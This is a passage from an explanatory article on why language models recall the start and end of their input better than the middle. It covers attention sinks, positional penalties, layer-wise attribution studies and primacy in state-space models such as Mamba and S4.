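The paper reports accuracies only as curves, with paired significance tests. They show that disrupting these layers removed primacy while leaving recall of the last few items intact. But dropout on a whole layer disturbs much more than its attention sink. Running span also requires recalling at most seven items, so it may simply be easier for a damaged model.

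In GPT-2 Small, disrupting attention to the first token harmed recall of the entire list, whereas disrupting attention to a later position harmed recall of only the item there and its neighbours. The attention sink at the first token therefore seems to help the model retrieve items from anywhere in the list, not just the beginning.

The main results also held in a task closer to predicting text. Each model saw 64 random symbols, then a short run repeated from that list, and had to continue the run. When Salvatore and colleagues drew the runs evenly from the whole list, or mostly from its last seven positions, accuracy was close to its maximum. When each trial included one run of each kind, both GPT-2 models developed a clear U-shape and Llama developed a much weaker one. Disrupting the sinks again had no significant effect when the runs came mostly from the end.

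However, the size of a sink doesn't reliably predict how uneven recall will be. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* trained four models of about one million parameters with different kinds of attention and memory. It measured the recency gap, accuracy for facts in the last quarter of the input minus accuracy for facts in the first quarter. The recency gap and the attention on the first token changed independently, and in one case the gap was reversed. Models this small may behave differently from large ones. For example, gated attention shrinks the sink in larger models but didn't in these.

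### What a distance penalty can and can't explain

Recency can also come from the positional encoding. Suppose 1,000 tokens have equal attention scores, and the model subtracts 0.01 from a token's score for every position between it and the query, as ALiBi does with a slope of 0.01. The weight of a token $x$ positions back is then proportional to $e^{-0.01x}$:

| Group of tokens | Total weight without the penalty | Total weight with the penalty |
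|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 10% | 0.008% |
| Middle 100 | 10% | 0.7% |
| Last 100 | 10% | 63% |

A token 500 positions back would need a score 5 higher than the last token's to receive the same weight. The penalty therefore strongly favours recent tokens over middle ones, but it reduces the weight of the first tokens even more, so it can't produce a U-shape unless something else favours the start, such as the causal mask or the sink.

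The same objection applies to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), which names the decay of rotary encoding with distance as the root cause of the neglect of middle tokens. A steady decay would make the beginning of the input the weakest part, not the middle. Rotary encoding also does not favour nearby tokens before training.

*Found in the middle* provides more direct evidence that attention is uneven, reporting that tokens at both ends of the input receive more attention than those in the middle, regardless of relevance. Correcting the attention weights for this bias helped models find relevant information in the middle and improved their answers on tasks with retrieved documents by up to 15 percentage points over existing methods. This suggests that misplaced attention accounts for at least part of the lost accuracy in those models.

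### Why ordinary text rewards recency

Even without a distance penalty, training can teach a model to favour recent tokens, because nearby words are often the most useful for predicting the next one. An adjective limits which noun can follow, and a verb limits its object. Salvatore and colleagues also cite research showing that in news articles, emails and social media, items that appeared recently are more likely to appear again.

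The rule for attention scores turns this regularity into a preference. Suppose three earlier tokens have equal attention weights, and their token scores, multiplied by the label, average 0.5 for the nearest, 0.25 for the next and 0.15 for the farthest. The average output is 0.3. If the errors are equally large in all examples, the average pushes on the three attention scores are proportional to

$$\tfrac13(0.5-0.3)=0.067,\qquad \tfrac13(0.25-0.3)=-0.017,\qquad \tfrac13(0.15-0.3)=-0.05 .$$

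The nearest token gains attention and the other two lose it, provided that the keys carry information about position. Short distances are common in training text, which may add to this effect.

Even so, a model that attends more to recent tokens doesn't always follow the information in them. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave models a statement that contradicted a fact they had learned, then asked about that fact. In one setting, Pythia-2.8B followed the statement 92.5% of the time when other prose separated it from the question, but only 40.7% of the time when it came immediately before the question. When the surrounding text consisted of similar statements about capital cities, models typically followed the statement least often when it was in the middle.

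### Does recency or primacy grow with depth?

The theory of the causal mask predicts that influence shifts towards the first token as layers are added. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) seems to find the opposite. In GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, recency bias grew steadily with depth, while primacy bias was weak and mostly limited to the early layers.

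In one experiment, researchers moved a ten-word window through a text one word at a time, so that each word they analysed appeared once at every position. At each layer, they used a method called layer conductance to calculate how much the vector at each position contributed to the score of the next token. This method gradually changes the input embeddings from zero to their actual values. At each step, it multiplies the change in a vector by how sensitive the score is to that vector. It then adds up the products from all the steps.

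If all positions mattered equally, the last two words would account for 20% of the total. Their share was about 30% to 40% in the early layers, and in the final layer the last word accounted for almost all of the total. The first two words' share started above 25% in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo but was lower in later layers. In Phi-2, it was low throughout.

Much of the conflict arises because the two sides measure different things. Rahimi and colleagues measure how much the prediction depends on the vector at each position in a given layer. The mask theory describes how much each input token has contributed to the last position's vector by that layer. As that vector takes in more content from earlier tokens, the prediction depends less on the vectors at other positions. In the final layer, the model predicts from the last position's vector alone.

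The earlier four-token network shows both trends at once. It has equal attention weights and eight layers, each of which keeps half its input:

| Layers completed | Prediction's dependence on the first position | On the last position | First token's share of the last vector | Last token's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
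| 6 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

The two middle columns show recency growing and primacy shrinking, as Rahimi and colleagues found. The last two show the growing primacy that the mask theory predicts. Both pairs describe the same untrained network, so an increase in recency with depth, by the measure in the middle columns, is not evidence against the theory.

### What the difference in measures leaves unexplained

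The two measures agree at the input, before any tokens have mixed, so the comparison is fairer in the early layers. In the model of an untrained network with equal attention weights, 24 layers and a tenth of each layer's output coming from attention, the first two of ten tokens have about 53% of the influence and the last two about 13%. Rahimi and colleagues found much less primacy and much more recency, even in the early layers.

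Residual connections could explain part of this gap, since a model that mixes tokens less than this one would keep more of the last token. Training probably contributes too, because trained heads often attend to nearby words instead of spreading their weights evenly.

Input length also matters. When Rahimi and colleagues extended the window to 50 words, recency still grew with depth and primacy remained weak, but the dip in the middle became more pronounced. They did not include Llama-3 in this check. Even 50 words is far shorter than the inputs on which researchers measure losses in the middle, so these profiles don't show how strong primacy is at thousands of tokens.

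The profiles barely changed when Rahimi and colleagues shuffled the words of a story, with correlations above 0.99 across texts. They conclude that the pattern comes from the model rather than the text, and in one place they call its origin architectural. The shuffling supports only the first claim, because a preference learned from ordinary text would also persist when the model reads shuffled text, and they didn't measure untrained models. The high correlations are also less surprising in the later layers, where one position dominates every profile.

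However, function words such as "the" and "of" contributed relatively more near the end of the window, while content words such as nouns and verbs contributed relatively more at the beginning. We would expect this pattern if the models had learned to use mainly nearby words for grammar but also more distant ones for topic.

### Primacy and recency without attention

State-space models such as Mamba have no attention weights, so they can show whether primacy and recency require attention. At every token, each channel updates its memory:

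$$h_t=a_t\,h_{t-1}+b_t\,x_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the new input, $b_t$ controls how strongly the channel stores it, and $a_t$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old memory remains. By token $t$, what the channel stored at token $j$ has been multiplied by every $a$ from $j+1$ to $t$. If $a$ is always 0.9, 12% is left after 20 tokens, and if $a$ is always 0.999, 88% is left after 128 tokens.

Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 short statements such as "Mike likes Sara", then asked it to complete one of them. Accuracy was higher for statements near the start and end of the list than for those in the middle. The recency effect follows from the decay of the model's memory, since the latest statements have had the least time to fade. Inserting random tokens between the list and the question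 lowered accuracy, especially for recent statements.

Researchers traced primacy to channels with very slow decay, concentrated in a few layers. Erasing these channels' memory while the model read the first statement sharply reduced recall of that statement, but doing the same to as many random channels had little effect. The slow channels therefore help carry the first statement to the end. The test doesn't show whether they also carry later statements, because the researchers erased the memory only during the first one.

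Slow decay can't fully explain primacy either. Information a channel stores at the start goes through more decay steps than information it stores in the middle, so if both were stored equally strongly, the middle should remain at least as strong. The beginning must have some other advantage, possibly that the first statement enters an empty memory. When Airlangga and colleagues filled layer 31's memory with random positive numbers at the start, recall of middle statements improved and the U-shape flattened.

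The dip was also deeper when every statement used the same verb than when the verbs varied. As with the maths problems that Zhang and colleagues used, the dip is deepest when the content in the middle is easy to confuse with what surrounds it.

Falcon Mamba learned from ordinary text, so its biases could partly reflect how people write. Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on random integers. The models read 64, 128 or 256 different integers, then judged whether each of a series of integers had been in the list. S4, an earlier state-space model, recognised the first integers best and showed no recency effect. When tested right after the list, it was worst at recognising the latest integers. Primacy remained even when Morita froze the matrices that govern the memory. The model still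 learned the size of its time steps and tended towards small ones, which preserve old information longer but make neighbouring items harder to tell apart.

An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, recognised items equally well at every position on the same task. Salvatore and colleagues' recurrent network showed strong primacy, but it had to reproduce a whole list instead of checking one item at a time. Reading in one direction can therefore lead to primacy but doesn't always.

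Attention isn't necessary for primacy or recency, and T5 shows that a model can have attention without primacy. In language models, attention can still contribute to primacy, because the causal mask and the sink can favour the beginning in ways that a state-space model can't reproduce. Morita overlooks the causal mask when he argues that primacy in transformers must come from the data or the task because attention has no built-in sense of order. His experiment couldn't test this argument, because the transformer solved the task perfectly at every length and vocabulary size he could run.
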